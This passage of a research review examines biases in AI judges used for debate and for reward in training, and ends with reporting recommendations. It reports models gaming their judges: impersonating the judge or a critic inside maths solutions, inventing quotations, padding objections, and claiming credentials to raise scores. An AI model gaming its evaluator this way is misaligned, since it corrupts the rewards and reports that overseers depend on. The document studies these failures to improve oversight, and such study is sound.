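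The trained judge was five points more accurate when the misleading cue was present, though a judge that ignored the cue should do about equally well with and without it. For cues such as citations and confident wording, both the training examples and the test put the cue on a wrong answer, so the judge may have learned to treat a citation as a sign of a bad answer. If so, it would penalise a right answer for citing a source, much as the retrained judge in *DialDefer* became too sceptical of speakers on some questions. Putting the cue on the better answer in half the tests would reveal this.

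#### Consistency that doesn't carry over

De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues also trained their smaller model to write better arguments about moral dilemmas. The model compared its own arguments in both orders, and the researchers counted a verdict as a tie if it changed with the order. After training, reversing the two options changed 6.6% of the model's decisions on a separate set of difficult moral choices, down from 14.3%.

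Its moral judgment didn't improve in other ways. It sided with both parties to a conflict, depending on who told the story, about as often as before (44.0% against 45.3%). Its accuracy at identifying the morals of fables fell from 56.5% to 53.4%.

The training made the model less consistent at comparing other people's arguments, raising the share of pairs without a consistent winner from 33.5% to 47.3%. A low flip rate on one task is therefore poor evidence that a judge will be consistent on another, and developers have to repeat the test on the material they want it to judge.

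### When verdicts become rewards

Most of the studies so far used a finished model as the judge and looked at its verdicts. Debate was originally proposed as a training method, in which the verdicts change how the debaters behave. A small bias in the judge can matter more during training, which reinforces whatever behavior wins debates.

An early example is *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, from 2024. Two copies of a small Llama 3 model debated questions about a story that the judge couldn't read. At each turn, the model being trained wrote two speeches, and the debate continued separately from each. A fine-tuned GPT-4-Turbo judged the finished debates. A speech's reward was the judge's average confidence in that debater's side, and training made the speech with the higher reward more likely.

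This training raised the judge's accuracy by four percentage points, and the debaters quoted 96% more words from the story. Consultants trained in a similar way became more persuasive but did not make the judge more accurate.

The researchers calculated the judge's confidence from the probability that it would write each debater's name, so a preference for a name could directly affect the reward. They randomised the order in which the judge saw the debaters. When comparing the skill of two models, they had the models debate each question twice, switching sides the second time.

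#### Biases that become noise

Randomising the order limits what a debater can learn from position bias. Suppose one speech deserves a confidence of 72% and an alternative deserves 68%, but the judge adds ten points for speaking last and subtracts ten for speaking first. If the better speech comes first and the weaker one last, they receive 62% and 78%, and training favours the weaker one. Over many random draws, the bias affects both speeches equally, so the better speech scores higher on average.

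The bias then slows learning without steering it in a particular direction. Averaging four judgments in random order would still leave a typical error of five points due to the slot. Judging once in each order would remove this error, provided the slot effect is equally strong both ways. Comparing both alternatives in the same slot would also remove it.

Drawing the speaking order at random works for finished speeches because the debater can't choose its slot. It works less well if the debaters take turns and know who will speak last, because the last speaker can learn to save an accusation until nobody can answer it. The draw only changes which debater gets that opportunity. Simultaneous closing speeches would remove it.

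#### Tricks the debater controls

A debater controls what it claims about itself. If calling itself a physician raises the judge's confidence from 68% to 76% whether it speaks first or second, randomising the order won't reduce that gain. Training will then encourage the claim, and both debaters may eventually learn to make it. Their advantages might cancel out, but the judge would read two empty claims and have less argument to judge.

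Such tricks sway some judges more than others. In tests by Zhou and colleagues, adding citations or appeals to authority to the worse answer reversed 3.1% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's correct verdicts and 62.5% of those from Prometheus-7B, a model trained specifically for judging. Developers could remove unverified credentials from the speeches.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), a model learned tricks of this kind while training on maths problems. A weaker judge voted eight times on whether each answer was correct, and the model's reward was the share of votes in its favour. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure progress.

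Without an opponent, the model's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. It adopted an authoritative tone and added comments that impersonated the judge or a critic. About 90% of its solutions contained an impersonation 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%. Neutral headings wouldn't have prevented this, because the model wrote the impersonated comments inside its own text.

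The team then had the same model play a critic, which was rewarded more when the judge rejected the solution. Late in training, the impersonations no longer appeared, although the model still took mathematical shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed. The judge remained better at telling right answers from wrong ones than it had been without a critic. The highest accuracy was 74.7% with a critic and 72.6% without one. Training directly on the right answers reached 77.3%.

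In early runs without a word limit, the critic learned to write longer and longer objections and won almost every debate, so the researchers limited it to between 50 and 150 words. When they weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations and used bold type and capitals for emphasis. It still became adversarial when instructed to be honest and confirm correct solutions, because the reward favoured objections.

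In the main protocol, "Alice" always presented the solution and "Bob" always criticised it afterwards. The protocol never varied name, role and speaking order separately, so its results can't distinguish a preference for one from a preference for another. Taking eight votes reduces random variation but doesn't remove any preference for the last speaker, which would affect all eight votes.

Such a preference needn't ruin training. If it lowered the reward for every solution by the same amount, training would still favour the same solutions. It would do more harm if the judge rejected almost everything, because right and wrong solutions would then earn nearly the same reward. The team also tried giving Alice a closing rebuttal, which helped when the judge was weak but gave no advantage with the standard judge in preliminary runs.

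A second judge can help detect tricks that work only on the judge supplying the rewards. In the 2024 self-play study, debaters that did well with the trained judge also did well with an untrained GPT-4o (a correlation of 0.98). For consultants the correlation was only 0.51, which suggests they had learned to exploit the trained judge. But both judges came from OpenAI and could share a weakness, so a model from another developer would be a stronger test.

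### What a study using an AI judge should report

- The judge's exact version, its full prompt, and how the transcript reached it, including the message role.
- How the researchers assigned speaking order, presentation position, labels and sides, and which of these changed together.
- The flip rate and how many flips went to each slot, next to the rate of change when the judge sees an identical prompt again.
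- Accuracy on all cases and on the consistent ones, the share of split verdicts, and the rule for settling them.
- Results for each order and label separately, with the size of the changes on individual cases as well as the average.
- What the researchers removed to anonymise the text, and whether a classifier could still guess the author.
- For training, the same measurements before and after, the limits on what debaters could write, and the verdicts of a judge that did not supply the rewards.
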